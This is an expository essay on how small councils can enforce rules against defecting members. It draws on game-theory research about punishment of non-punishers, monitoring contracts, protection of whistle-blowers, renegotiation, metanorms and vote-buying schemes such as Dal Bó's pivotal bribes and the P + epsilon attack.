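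In the paper's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year (if we count time in years), a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. If the ruler and his rivals all have 30 captains, a captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year. That comes to 75 for all 30 and leaves the ruler 15. By Myerson's formulas, ruling honestly is worth 100 to him, after allowing for discounting and the risk of defeat. Under a weak court, a ruler who cheats keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenge, which is worth 360. The captains know this, so they don't believe his promises. To recruit them, he needs a strong court, which gives them the means to remove him if he cheats. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, so he pays and they fight.

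The captains need to coordinate just as B, C, D and E do. A leader with six captains could not pay them enough to make fighting a rival with 30 worthwhile, even if he gave them all the revenue. Each captain wants to join him only if many others do, so everyone supporting him and nobody supporting him can both be equilibria.

The model also explains why captains would report the ruler truthfully. A captain who has received his pay holds a position worth 10 in peacetime, and he would lose it if he complained falsely, because a complaint ends all trust at court. A captain whom the ruler has cheated has already lost his position and gains nothing by complaining. He complains in the model because he has nothing to lose, but even a small risk of revenge could keep him quiet.

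A court protects only the people its members regard as their own. If the captains think of some group as outsiders, the ruler can cheat that group and keep his captains' trust. Weingast worried about this asymmetry. Which groups the court protects depends on the expectations its members share.

Ivan the Terrible and Stalin seem to contradict the theory, since both terrorized their own courtiers and stayed in power. Myerson answers that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to coordinate against him, and that the people who first helped him to power failed to foresee what he would do. This may well be right, but historical cases can hardly refute the theory if every tyrant can be explained as his early supporters' mistake. The strongest part of the theory is the narrower claim that a ruler whom nobody can punish has trouble making believable promises.

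### Why the enforcers keep to the rule

People can do the same things after a law is passed as before. Basu argues in *The republic of beliefs* that a law changes behavior by acting as a focal point, changing what people expect of one another. This would explain why some well-drafted laws have no effect: nobody expected anyone else to follow them.

A driver slows down because he expects a fine, but why would a police officer bother to stop him? Treating the law as a focal point seems to explain the driver's behavior but take the officer's for granted. Basu raises this objection himself, and in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* he answers that the officer fears his boss will punish him for not doing his job. The boss has the same kind of reason to punish him. Politicians, judges and officials all have their own interests too, and ultimately only their beliefs about one another sustain the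 system.

Like Hurwicz's circle of guards, this arrangement works only if members expect future rounds. Basu accepts that such conventions break down when there is a known last round, and our case has one because it consists of a single round.

There is a better reply for a council whose members suffer from the defection themselves. When each colleague loses 4 from A's defection, nobody has to make the three expected voters vote, since each loses 3 more by staying away than by voting. They need a focal point only to settle which three will vote. When A robs only B and C, though, no announcement or tradition will make D vote, because he would lose by voting whatever he expected the others to do. A focal point can only select an equilibrium that already exists. The objection is therefore right about councils in which an enforcer loses more by enforcing than he gains, and those councils have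 to change the payoffs as well.

Bylaws also can't foresee every case. Basu gives the example of an army that suddenly has to run up one of ten hills, with no time to discuss which. It wins if all the soldiers choose the same hill and loses otherwise. The soldiers can solve this by agreeing beforehand on a commander whose shout they will all follow. A council can give its chair the same role by letting him announce that a certain act is an offense and that the vote is today. His power rests entirely on the members' belief that the others will listen to him, so having two rival chairs may be worse than having none.

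### How a defector can keep his colleagues apart

Expectations can also work in the defector's favor, as Basu shows with his Incarceration Game. A tyrant rules 10 million citizens and will fall if a million of them protest. Each citizen values protesting at 100 and loses 200 if he goes to jail, so he protests as long as his chance of jail is below one half. The jail has room for only ten people. If a million people protest and the tyrant picks ten of them at random, each protester's chance of jail is 1 in 100,000.

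The tyrant announces that he will jail the ten oldest protesters. The ten oldest citizens therefore stay at home. The next ten realize that they would then be the oldest people in the street, so they stay at home too. The same reasoning applies to each group down to the youngest citizen, so nobody protests and the tyrant never has to arrest anyone.

The same trick works on a small council. Suppose A can impose a loss of 5 on one colleague who votes against him, whether or not the motion passes. If he picks the voter at random, each of three voters expects to lose 1.7 from the threat and 1 from voting. That total of 2.7 is less than the 4 each would lose if A went unpunished, so they vote. If A instead announces that he will punish whichever voter comes first in the alphabet, B loses 6 by voting and at most 4 by staying away, so B stays away. C is then first in line and stays away for the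 same reason, followed by D and E. The motion gets no votes, although A can do no more harm than before.

The threat works in this way if the order of punishment is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Basu thinks that in practice a tyrant can often manage with less. But the threat can fail if somebody ignores it, and he mentions Gandhi, Mandela and Havel as people whom threats would not have moved. On the council, if B votes despite the threat, A's one punishment falls on her, and C and D can vote safely. Even one of Hurwicz's intervenors, who value the rules for their own sake, may therefore be useful, provided that he is first in line for punishment.

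### Paying somebody to look

So far we have assumed that A's colleagues know what he is doing. Finding out takes work, and the better the council deters defection, the less there is to find. If A never defects, a member who reports "nothing to see" without looking is always right. But if A realizes that nobody is looking, he can start to defect.

Rahman designed his contract for this problem. In his opening story, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to check the till, so she pays Bob to check every night that the money in it matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she offers a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he will report whichever result earns the bonus without counting.

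Ann solves this by secretly taking some money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that everything is in order. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn him his wage.

Rahman then works out the payments for a firm with a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday 1 and watching him costs Robinson 1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he watches. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. She also chooses at random the days on which Robinson should watch. Suppose she tells Friday to work nine times out of ten and tells Robinson to watch half the time. Neither man gets anything on days when Robinson isn't supposed to watch. For the days when he is, Rahman's formulas give the following payments.

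| The owner's secret instruction to Friday | Robinson reports that Friday worked | Robinson reports that Friday shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Robinson gets 1.11, Friday gets 2 | Neither gets anything |
| Shirk | Neither gets anything | Robinson gets 10, Friday gets nothing |

If Robinson watches and tells the truth, his average pay is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which leaves him 1 after the effort. He also averages 1 if he rests and gives the same report every time. Always reporting that Friday worked earns him 1.11 nine times out of ten, and always reporting that Friday shirked earns him 10 one time in ten. Watching is as good as guessing, and slightly higher payments would make it better. When the owner tells Friday to work, Friday doesn't know whether Robinson is watching, and an even chance of being paid 2 just covers his effort.

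If Friday shirks on a day when he should be working, Robinson gets nothing for reporting it. But Robinson cannot tell a real offense from a test. Since he expects Friday to follow instructions, he assumes the shirking is a test and reports it.

Many organizations run tests of this sort. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. In New York, police investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand in the wallets with all the money. Rahman cites these cases to show that his contract is less contrived than it looks. The cases don't measure how much harder anyone worked because of the tests.

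Rarer tests require a larger reward for detecting one. Robinson must get 10 for a correct report of shirking if there is one test in ten, and 100 if there is one in a hundred. If the owner cannot pay that much, she has to test more often and lose more of Friday's work. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss by telling Friday to give a harmless sign instead, such as changing the color of his socks.

The contract's greatest weakness is collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, Robinson can collect his pay without checking on him. Rahman points out that keeping quiet can also be an equilibrium for the two men, and that different payments can discourage Friday from telling the truth. But he admits that with only these two men, nothing stops Robinson from buying the information.

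A council would also need somebody to run the tests. Robinson can't do it, because he would never confirm that Friday had worked if he had to pay Friday's wages himself. The best version for a council adds a second worker, Saturday. The owner sometimes tells one of the two workers to shirk, but never both. Robinson pays each worker he reports as having worked, and he pays penalties when his report doesn't match the owner's instructions. The payments among the three always add up to zero, so the owner neither gains nor loses money and has no reason to lie about what she told the workers. A council could therefore choose one of its own members by lot to give the secret instructions, and nobody would need to check whether he was keeping the money, though the council would still have to make Robinson pay what he owed.

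### Protecting the member who reports

A council member may learn of another member's defection without any effort and still not report it, because the defector can retaliate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, studied how an authority should respond to accusations it cannot verify when the accused may retaliate.

The model has an official who may be corrupt, a monitor who sees whether he is, and an authority that hears the monitor's report. The authority first commits to two rates of intervention, one for cases with an accusation and one for cases without. The official then chooses whether to be corrupt and threatens the monitor. He cannot see what she reports, only whether the authority intervenes, so he can only threaten to retaliate if it does.

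If every accusation leads to an intervention, and nothing else does, an intervention proves that the monitor talked. An official can then threaten her with something terrible if she reports him. She keeps quiet, so no intervention follows and he never has to carry out the threat.

If the authority also intervenes occasionally when nobody has complained, an intervention no longer proves that the monitor talked. To keep her quiet, the official has to punish her after every intervention, including those she did not cause, because otherwise his threat would be empty. Retaliation takes effort and may expose him to further trouble, so keeping her quiet is now a burden on him even when she says nothing.

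In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical examples, corruption raises the official's payoff by 5, and an intervention lowers it by 10 if he is corrupt. Each unit of harm he does to the monitor lowers his payoff by 20. The monitor gains 4 from an intervention against a corrupt official if she reported him and 1 if she did not. We can use the paper's formulas to compare three policies.

| Intervention after an accusation | Intervention without one | Harm he must threaten to keep her quiet | His expected loss if she keeps quiet | Is corruption worth 5 to him? |
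|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | just over 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 5.2% | 4.2 | 4.9 | Yes, barely |
| 50% | 5.2% | 4.3 | 5.04 | No |

Under the last policy he doesn't gain by letting her talk, either. She would report him, and an even chance of losing 10 cancels his gain of 5. The change from the second row to the third is surprising because the authority deters corruption by acting on only half of the accusations. When the authority responds less sharply to accusations, an intervention is weaker evidence that she talked. He then needs a harsher threat to frighten her into silence, and he loses more if he carries it out.

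In this example, however, ignoring half the accusations matters much less than intervening without an accusation. An authority that acted on every accusation could also deter the official by intervening in about 5.4% of cases without an accusation. Acting on only half the accusations lowers that rate by just a fraction of a percentage point. For a council that finds it hard to ignore an accusation, acting on all of them and adding random inspections would be simpler and almost as good.

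In the model, a council also learns little from an absence of complaints. If it uses only one policy, any rate of complaints is compatible with any amount of corruption, because few complaints could mean that members are honest or that they are afraid to report. The paper attributes the 99.1% positive feedback that an earlier study found on eBay to fear of retaliation. It recommends raising the rate of unprompted interventions until people start to complain, then raising the rates of intervention with and without a complaint in the same proportion. This leaves a monitor's incentive to report unchanged, so a change in the number of complaints reveals a change in the behavior being monitored.

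Random interventions protect malicious accusers as well as honest ones, because someone who accuses an honest colleague to harm him can blame the intervention on chance. They may also encourage corruption if they hurt honest members, since honesty then no longer keeps a member out of trouble. Both dangers are smaller if the intervention is only an inspection, which can clear an innocent member, and if the council punishes nobody without further evidence.

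The authority's promise to act at random is also hard to keep, because members with a believable accusation in front of them are unlikely to agree to ignore it on the toss of a coin. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest scrambling the answers before anyone receives them. For example, a council could collect reports on a form that changes half of the accusations to "no accusation" and 5.2% of the other answers to accusations. It would then inspect whenever the form showed an accusation, and nobody, including A's friends on the council, would know whether B had made one.

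This protects B only until the vote. If the inspection finds that A has been selling the property, his colleagues still have to decide whether to punish him, and if they vote by show of hands, he can see who votes against him. A secret ballot would protect the voters as well, but then the council couldn't tell which members had refused to punish A.

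## Punishing members who fail to punish

In the example so far, the council of five votes once and its members never deal with one another again, so D has no reason to provide the third vote when A robs only B and C. But most councils meet again, and if the others saw how D voted, they can punish him later for withholding his vote.

Without such a threat, enforcers do worse than the people who leave the work to them. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, express this second-order free-riding in one equation. Their model includes people who simply cooperate and people who cooperate but also punish defectors. On average a punisher earns

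(what a plain cooperator earns) − εy,

where ε is the burden of punishing one defector and y is the share of defectors in the population. Punishers therefore fall behind whenever there is anybody to punish, and in the model, strategies that do worse than average become rarer. An institution can reverse this by paying the people who punish or reward their peers. That raised cooperation substantially in the paper's simulations, while paying plain cooperators had little effect. However, the institution isn't a player in the game, so the model takes for granted that it will always act. A council's members have to supply the incentive themselves.

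### What good standing is worth

Suppose a member in good standing gets v from the council in every period, perhaps as a share of its income, and the others can withhold it. Voting against A costs D an amount c today. If D refuses, he saves c but loses v in every period from the next one on. In today's terms that loss is v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), where δ is the discount factor. The sum equals vδ/(1 − δ), so D votes if

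c ≤ vδ/(1 − δ),

which is the same as δ ≥ c/(c + v). With c = 1 and v = 0.5, the discount factor must be at least 2/3. If it is 0.9, good standing is worth 4.5 and D has every reason to vote. If it is 0.5, good standing is worth only 0.5, and he refuses.

The threat of losing his standing temporarily can be enough to make a patient member vote. With a discount factor of 0.9, he loses 1.2 if the punishment lasts three periods, which is enough, but only 0.86 if it lasts two, which isn't. If the others notice only half of all refusals, the expected loss is halved, and even a permanent loss of standing will make him vote only if his discount factor is at least 0.8.

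Under this condition, D will vote if he expects the others to punish a refusal, but the condition gives no reason to expect that they will. A council in which nobody votes and nobody is punished for not voting is still in equilibrium. And if withholding D's share takes some effort, each of his colleagues may prefer to leave that to the others too.

### A finite rulebook for an endless chain

Hurwicz's regress of guardians here takes the form of a chain of punishments, each enforcing the one before. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) study this chain in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The *folk theorem* is the result that, if players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him.

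The chain of punishments is a problem if each must be harsher than the one before. Suppose that each round of punishment lowers the punished member's payoff by 0.5 and each of his colleagues' payoffs by 1, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Each punisher then loses 1.9 over a two-round punishment, so the council must threaten anyone who refuses to take part with six rounds. But each punisher would lose 4.7 over those six rounds, while a member who refused would lose only 4.5 even if he were punished forever. The council therefore cannot credibly threaten six rounds.

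Fudenberg and Maskin summarize a way to simplify the chain of punishments, found by the economist Dilip Abreu. Whenever a member departs from the agreed plan, the others switch to the equilibrium that is worst for him, whatever happened before. A council of five then needs only six plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each member. If B refuses to help punish A, the council drops A's punishment and starts B's. If C refuses to help punish B, it starts C's. This set of plans, called a *penal code*, covers refusals at every level without a separate rule for each. Each plan is an equilibrium, so no member gains by departing from it alone.

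Fudenberg and Maskin use this idea and also reward the punishers. In our example, suppose that every punishment lasts two rounds and that members who carry it out get an extra 0.15 per round from then on. A member who refuses to punish saves 1.9, but he loses 0.5 in each of the next two rounds, worth 0.86 today, and the bonus, worth 1.2. He would lose about 2.1 in total, which is more than he saves, so he punishes. The same calculation applies whether he is punishing a defector or someone who refused to punish one, so the punishments never have to get longer.

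The reward works only if the council can favor the punishers over the offender. If all five members always received the same payoff, the council could not reward B without also rewarding A. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases with a condition called *full dimensionality*, which roughly means that the members' payoffs can vary independently.

### Auditing the auditors

These rules assume that everybody sees what everybody else did. In the ring of auditors that Levine and Modica modeled, each member sees only an unreliable sign of whether his neighbor did his job. A member will carry out an audit if its burden is no greater than

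(chance of another round) × (rise in the chance of a bad report if he skips it) × (penalty).

Suppose an audit costs 1 and a bad report brings a penalty of 10. A member who did his audit gets a bad report 10% of the time, and one who skipped it gets one 60% of the time. Skipping saves 1 but adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the expected penalty if there is another round. A member is therefore at least as well off auditing if the chance of another round is one in five or higher. If skipping raised the chance of a bad report only from 10% to 15%, it would add just 0.5 to the expected penalty, and nobody would audit even if another round were certain.

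Running more audit rounds than necessary is wasteful because obedient members also lose from them. Suppose a penalty of 5 for a bad report would be just enough to keep members from shirking the original project. Since the actual penalty is 10, the first audit is needed only half the time. With the same 10% error rate, each member still loses 1.25 on average when everyone obeys, half from the work of auditing and half from undeserved penalties.

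This gives the members a reason to cancel the audits. Once the project is over, audits can't change what anyone did, so members who can easily meet again will agree to cancel them. Members who foresee this will shirk from the start. Economists call such a later agreement *renegotiation*. Levine and Modica conclude that later meetings must be costly, and they imagine members smashing their cell phones with a hammer at the end of the first meeting. In our example, a meeting to cancel the audits would have to cost each member at least 1.25.

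A council that meets every Monday seems badly placed to resist the temptation to forgive, but if it will face the same temptation again, its members have a reason to be strict, because they can see that forgiving A now may encourage B later. This reason is absent from Levine and Modica's model, where the members carry out their project only once, so forgiveness has no effect on later conduct.

A council can also choose punishments that benefit the other members, such as a fine they share or a demotion that opens a place for one of them. The others then don't want to cancel the punishment, but they also gain from convicting an innocent member. Exclusion reduces this risk if the others lose the excluded member's company or work.

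### Expulsion with a known last round

*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) begins with a parable about forgiveness. A tribe has decided to expel anyone who avoids the hunt, but a strong man called Uurguu stays at home. He argues that he will have as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow, and that everybody will have more meat if he does. He asks the tribe to overlook his absence, and it immediately expels him.

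The paper explains how this can be rational even when everyone knows which round is the last. A known last round normally destroys cooperation, as it did in the ring of auditors, but expulsion can persist despite it. Suppose that in each round our five members first vote on whom to expel for that round. Those who remain then decide whether to contribute to a shared project. A member who contributes gives up 3 and produces 2 for every member, including himself. If all five contribute, each gets 5 × 2 − 3 = 7. A member who keeps his 3 while the others contribute gets 8. An expelled member loses 4 that round and may return in the next.

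In the last round nobody contributes, since no punishment can follow. Everyone in the group gets 0, whether it has five members or four, so the others lose nothing by expelling A, which makes the threat credible. In the round before, A gains 1 by not contributing but then loses 4 through expulsion, so he contributes as long as his discount factor is at least one quarter.

In earlier rounds, expelling A hurts the others, because each loses the 2 that he would have produced. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen address this with a strategy called Banishment, which requires members to expel defectors, anyone who fails to vote for a required expulsion, anyone who fails to vote for expelling such a member, and so on. Members must also expel anyone who votes for an expulsion without cause. In the main version of the model, a single vote is enough to expel someone, but Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note that similar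 results hold if expulsion requires a majority, or even the votes of everyone except the accused.

The last case is the hardest because B can save A by voting no. In our example, doing so gains her at most 3 in that round, 2 from A's contribution and 1 from withholding her own. The others expel her in the next round, and she gets −4 instead of 7, or instead of 0 if that round is the last. With a discount factor of at least 0.75, she votes to expel A in either case.

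All of this works only if voting doesn't lower a member's payoff. In the last round, members are indifferent about expelling A, so if each vote lowered the voter's payoff by 1, as on our council, nobody would vote. The threat that supports the previous round would then disappear, and so would all the earlier threats. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that "a little morality" can solve this problem. The threat holds again if members' satisfaction from expelling a wrongdoer outweighs the burden of voting. Such satisfaction also removes the equilibrium in which everyone defects and nobody expels anyone. Kindness has the opposite effect, since a member who cares about A's welfare may refuse to expel him.

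Uurguu's argument is stronger than his fate suggests. The proof shows that no *single* member gains by sparing him. Before the last round, though, the whole tribe would gain if everyone spared him and treated this as the only exception. The equilibrium survives because the members don't make such decisions jointly, but a council exists to make joint decisions.

### Bad customs

The folk theorem applies to nearly every outcome, including those that everybody dislikes. In an example from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six people play two rounds. Each gets 25 per round if all follow a custom and 100 if nobody does. Someone who breaks the custom alone gets 40 that round, but the others then expel him and he loses 150 in the second. Nobody follows the custom in the last round, so a person who obeys in the first gets 25 + 100 = 125 in total, while one who breaks the custom alone gets 40 − 150 = −110.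 Everyone therefore obeys in the first round, although each would have had 200 if they had abandoned the custom together.

Levine and Modica's example of a harmful norm is the "code of blue silence", an unwritten rule that police officers do not report one another. Frank Serpico, a New York officer, told a commission on police corruption in 1971 that honest officers could not act without fear of reprisal from their colleagues. His testimony supports the claim that officers punished informers. Levine and Modica also claim that officers punished colleagues who tolerated an informer, and for this they jokingly cite their own "avid watching of movies about police corruption".

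Renegotiation would help in these cases, because people who can easily meet and cancel punishments can drop a bad custom. But they can also let off defectors. A council could make it easy to change a rule for the future but hard to suspend a punishment under the existing rule. Members could then drop a bad custom without letting A escape, although anyone punished under the old rule would still have to serve his term.

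### Merchants who broke an embargo

Medieval merchants had to discipline one another to hold a ruler to his promises. A ruler could promise to protect foreign traders and then seize their goods when they arrived, and he lost little if one merchant stayed away. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, interpret the historical evidence with a repeated-game model and conclude that merchant guilds emerged in the late Middle Ages to solve this problem. If the ruler cheated one merchant, the guild could organize an embargo by all of them. Merchants could believe his promises because he risked losing their trade if he broke them.

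An embargo tempts individual merchants to break it, because a ruler short of trade will offer good terms to anyone who comes. A guild is therefore thought to have needed a way to make its members comply. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute this. They reformulate the guilds' strategies to match the historical evidence more closely, as they see it, and find that a guild had to be able to limit its membership but needed no internal enforcement. This matters for councils because a group that chooses its members and punishments well may not need to punish anyone for failing to punish.

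It is also unclear how much good the guilds did. *Social Capital and Collusion*, a paper on the same guilds, traces several favorable views of them to the 1994 model, including Robert Putnam's claim that the guild tradition helped make northern Italy prosperous. An older theory treats guilds as monopolies. The two accounts are compatible, because merchants who can enforce a boycott of a dishonest ruler can also exclude outsiders from a profitable trade.

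### Metanorms

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to study whether people could come to punish non-punishers without anyone designing the rule. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) summarizes and extends his work. Axelrod gave each of 20 simulated agents a level of boldness, which was its willingness to break a norm, and a level of vengefulness, which was its probability of punishing agents that broke it. Successful agents had more offspring, with occasional random mutations.

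After 100 generations, two of the five runs of Axelrod's simulation had almost universal violation and almost no punishment. Axelrod's explanation was that vengeful agents first suppress boldness, but vengefulness then fades because punishing is a burden with no direct benefit. Boldness returns, and the norm collapses permanently. When Axelrod added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punished those that left a violation unpunished, every run ended with high vengefulness and low boldness.

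Sobkowicz objects that Axelrod used a single number for both an agent's willingness to punish violators and its willingness to punish non-punishers. When Sobkowicz let the two evolve separately in a population where every agent could observe every other, the willingness to punish non-punishers fell to zero. Nothing in the simulation punished an agent for lacking it. Axelrod's chain of punishment has only two levels, so its top level has the same weakness as a known last round. A penal code avoids this weakness because every failure to punish can itself be punished.

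The norm could still survive in Sobkowicz's fully connected population, because one agent was enough to punish any other. A rare mutant could therefore keep everyone compliant, as long as the penalty for a violation exceeded the gain and the penalty for not punishing exceeded the burden of vigilance. In networks where each agent had only a few neighbors, groups of violators survived even when the nominal penalty was well above the gain.

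A council usually needs several members to act together, and Sobkowicz simulated this too. Suppose an agent has five neighbors, each willing to punish a violation 20% of the time. The nominal penalty is 20, as in the simulations.

| Neighbors who must act together | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 13.4 |
| 2 | 26% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.2 |

The table assumes that willingness stays at 20%, but in the simulations it evolves. Sobkowicz simulated 2,000 agents with about five neighbors each and found that violations became common at smaller temptations when two or three neighbors had to agree to punish, though the overall pattern did not change radically. A council with a high threshold therefore needs its members to be much more willing to act than people need to be in a society where anyone can punish alone.

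Sobkowicz also replaced the metanorm with a bounty that gave enforcers part of the fine. Large bounties raised vengefulness, but boldness rose too. The agents that did best broke the norm while collecting bounties from other violators. A council that pays its members for convictions should therefore expect some of its most eager enforcers to be defectors.

### When bystanders punish the enforcers

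A member may also lose his good standing for punishing someone. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models a large population in which people respond to attacks on democratic institutions in one of three ways, and strategies that do better than average spread. Defenders confront the attackers, and disruptors join the attacks. The third group, the non-punishing public, spares disruptors and penalizes defenders for causing a conflict.

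Topaz assumes that defenders would beat disruptors if those were the only two groups. But non-punishers beat defenders even when no disruptors are present, for example because constant vigilance takes effort. If disruptors beat non-punishers, the three strategies form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Depending on the payoffs, the population either settles into a mixture or keeps returning to periods, each longer than the last, in which nearly everyone is a disruptor. In simulations with a finite population, the cycle stops once a strategy dies out, unless someone reintroduces it.

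In a second version, non-punishers and disruptors can each spread among the other. Defenders then disappear if the advantage of a few non-punishers among disruptors is at least

b / (1 + a/c).

Here b is the advantage a few defenders have among disruptors, a is the disadvantage they have among non-punishers, and c is the advantage a few disruptors have among non-punishers. If b = 2 and a = c = 1, the limit is 1, so non-punishers need only half the defenders' advantage to drive the defenders out. If the non-punishers' advantage is 0.5 and the remaining payoffs also have size 1, the formulas give a stable population of 13% defenders, 47% non-punishers and 40% disruptors.

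Some evidence supports each half of the third strategy. In survey experiments that Topaz cites, a hypothetical candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote, but only 3.5 in the scenarios most like real elections. Other studies found that uncivil debate lowers trust and that violent protest loses support. Topaz acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the people who spare norm-breakers are also the ones who penalize their opponents. The whole model depends on that link, and the model describes a large population rather than a council of five.

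A council is in danger if B's colleagues dislike quarrels more than defections. B then keeps her good standing by staying silent, and a patient member is the least likely to vote against A. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulations. When the institution penalized people who punished or rewarded their peers, peer enforcement broke down and cooperation fell.

### Punishing people who support defectors

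Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers a stricter norm, *second-order deterrence*: taking from exploiters and from anyone who shares with them. In the game, one player receives 60 and either splits it equally with the other or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short text that everyone can read. A language model reads both players' texts and decides what the first player's strategy requires.

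If everyone shares with cooperators and takes from exploiters, people who share with everybody do just as well as the rest while there are no exploiters, so nothing stops them from multiplying. The next exploiter would then profit from them. Glass proves that a single second-order deterrent makes unconditional sharing strictly less profitable than conditional sharing, provided the other players share with one another.

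Under this norm, second-order deterrents take from the most generous players, who share with everybody. Protectors follow a rival norm and treat each player as he would treat these unconditional sharers, so they take from second-order deterrents, who take from them in return. Glass started an evolutionary process from 2,000 random mixtures of nine strategies. Under strong selection, the unconditional sharers went extinct in 79.6% of the runs and survived under protection in the other 20.4%. These percentages depend on which nine strategies Glass included. The game also rules out secret misconduct, because every player's strategy is public and he cannot depart from its text.

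It was not always clear who deserved punishment. Glass had two other language models repeat all 81 decisions, and one agreed with the first model on 79 and the other on 78. All the disagreements were over borderline judgments about how one strategy treats others, including whether two of the nine strategies counted as supporters of exploiters.

### Honest dissent

A council has much less information than these language models, since it sees only how each member voted. Suppose it punishes anyone who votes to acquit a colleague whom the others convict. If A is guilty and his four colleagues are all loyal but each judges correctly only 80% of the time, they convict him by 3–1 exactly as often as by 4–0. The council would therefore punish a loyal member for an honest mistake after half of its correct convictions. Members would soon learn to vote with the expected majority, and innocent members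 would lose the protection that independent votes give them.

The council could wait to punish a member until he has dissented from three correct convictions in a row. At 80% accuracy, a loyal colleague dissents from one correct conviction in eight, so the chance that she dissents from three in a row is 1 in 512, while a member who never votes against anyone dissents every time. But waiting weakens the threat. If there is one case per period, a free-rider can save 1 three times before he loses anything. With v = 0.5, he votes to convict only if δ³ ≥ 2/3, which raises the required discount factor from 0.67 to 0.87. He could also vote to convict occasionally to break the pattern.

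A council can more safely punish members for neglecting duties that the others can check. A member can attend the hearing, examine the evidence, give reasons for his vote and help carry out the sentence, whatever he thinks of the verdict. Levine and Modica's auditors are similarly accountable for whether they do the audit. Such punishment deters laziness but not bribery, because a member whom A has paid can perform all these duties and still vote to acquit.

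## When the majority itself defects

Our council of five can still punish A if he bribes one colleague, but not if he bribes two. Whether he can afford to bribe two depends on how much each would lose by letting him go unpunished.

### The price of two votes

Suppose A approaches B and C, while D and E are certain to vote for the motion against him. If C stays away, B's vote is pivotal. She loses 1 if she votes and 4 if she stays away, so A has to pay her slightly more than 3 to stay away. The same is true of C, so A pays a little over 6 in total to gain 10.

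A gains from this even though his defection makes the group as a whole worse off, because he compensates only B and C and leaves D and E with their losses. If he had to compensate all four colleagues, he would lose. How many he has to compensate depends on the threshold.

| Votes needed to halt and punish A | Colleagues he must buy | Total bribes (just over) | What A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | −2 |
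| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

A low threshold therefore makes bribery more expensive, though it also lets fewer plotters act against an innocent member.

The accomplices may want more if they risk a fine. If the bribe is discovered with probability r and the fine is 30, each will ask for 3 + 30r, so A has to pay 6 + 60r in total. Bribery is no longer profitable for A once r exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. If A also risks a fine of 30, that threshold falls to about 4%.

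So a small chance of exposure is enough if somebody imposes the fine. This council won't, because a motion to fine B needs three votes from A, C, D and E, and A and C will refuse. The fine has to come from outside, for example from a court, or from a later council in which the three no longer have a majority. A delayed fine deters less. If the new council takes over in five periods and the discount factor is 0.9, a fine of 30 is worth only 17.7 today, so the chance of exposure has to be above 11%.

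### Bribes that nobody has to pay

A may not need to spend even 6. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes three neighbors who own a green area together and vote on whether to sell it cheaply to a developer. All three oppose the sale because each would lose, say, 10. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus 10 if his vote is pivotal. Each reasons that if his vote isn't pivotal, it won't change the result, so he may as well take the penny. If it is pivotal, the developer will cover his loss. All three therefore vote yes. Since no single vote is pivotal when the result is 3–0, the developer pays only three pennies in bribes.

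On our council, A doesn't need to offer the pennies, because a colleague who stays away already saves 1. He promises each colleague 3.01, payable only if her absence decided the outcome, that is, if exactly two of the others voted. B's payoffs are then as follows.

| How many of C, D and E vote | B votes | B stays away, no promise | B stays away, with A's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
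| 2 | −1 | −4 | −0.99 |
| 0 or 1 | −5 | −4 | −4 |

With A's promise, B, C, D and E are each better off staying away, whatever the others do. The motion gets no votes, so no single absence makes the difference and A owes nothing.

Three of these promises are enough. If B, C and D stay away, the motion fails by two votes even if E turns up, so A still owes nothing. If he makes promises only to B and C, and D and E both vote, the motion still fails, but the absences of B and C are both decisive and he owes 6.02. Two truly loyal colleagues therefore can't stop A, but they do force him to pay.

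Dal Bó proves that an outsider can use this method to get a proposal through a committee of any size, under any voting rule short of unanimity. The members can't protect themselves by talking it over first, since each does better by accepting the offer even if the others promise to refuse. But they must believe that the briber would pay if he owed the money. A company that deals with one legislature after another might keep its word to protect its reputation.

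A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed conditions, can also make such a promise believable by guaranteeing payment. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar scheme that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on a fact, such as an exchange rate, and earn a reward of, say, 1 for agreeing with the majority. An attacker promises 1.01 to anyone who votes for a false answer, payable only if the true answer wins. A false vote then earns 1.01 if the true answer wins and 1 if the false answer wins, while a true vote earns 1 or nothing. Everyone therefore votes for the false answer, it wins, and the attacker pays nothing.

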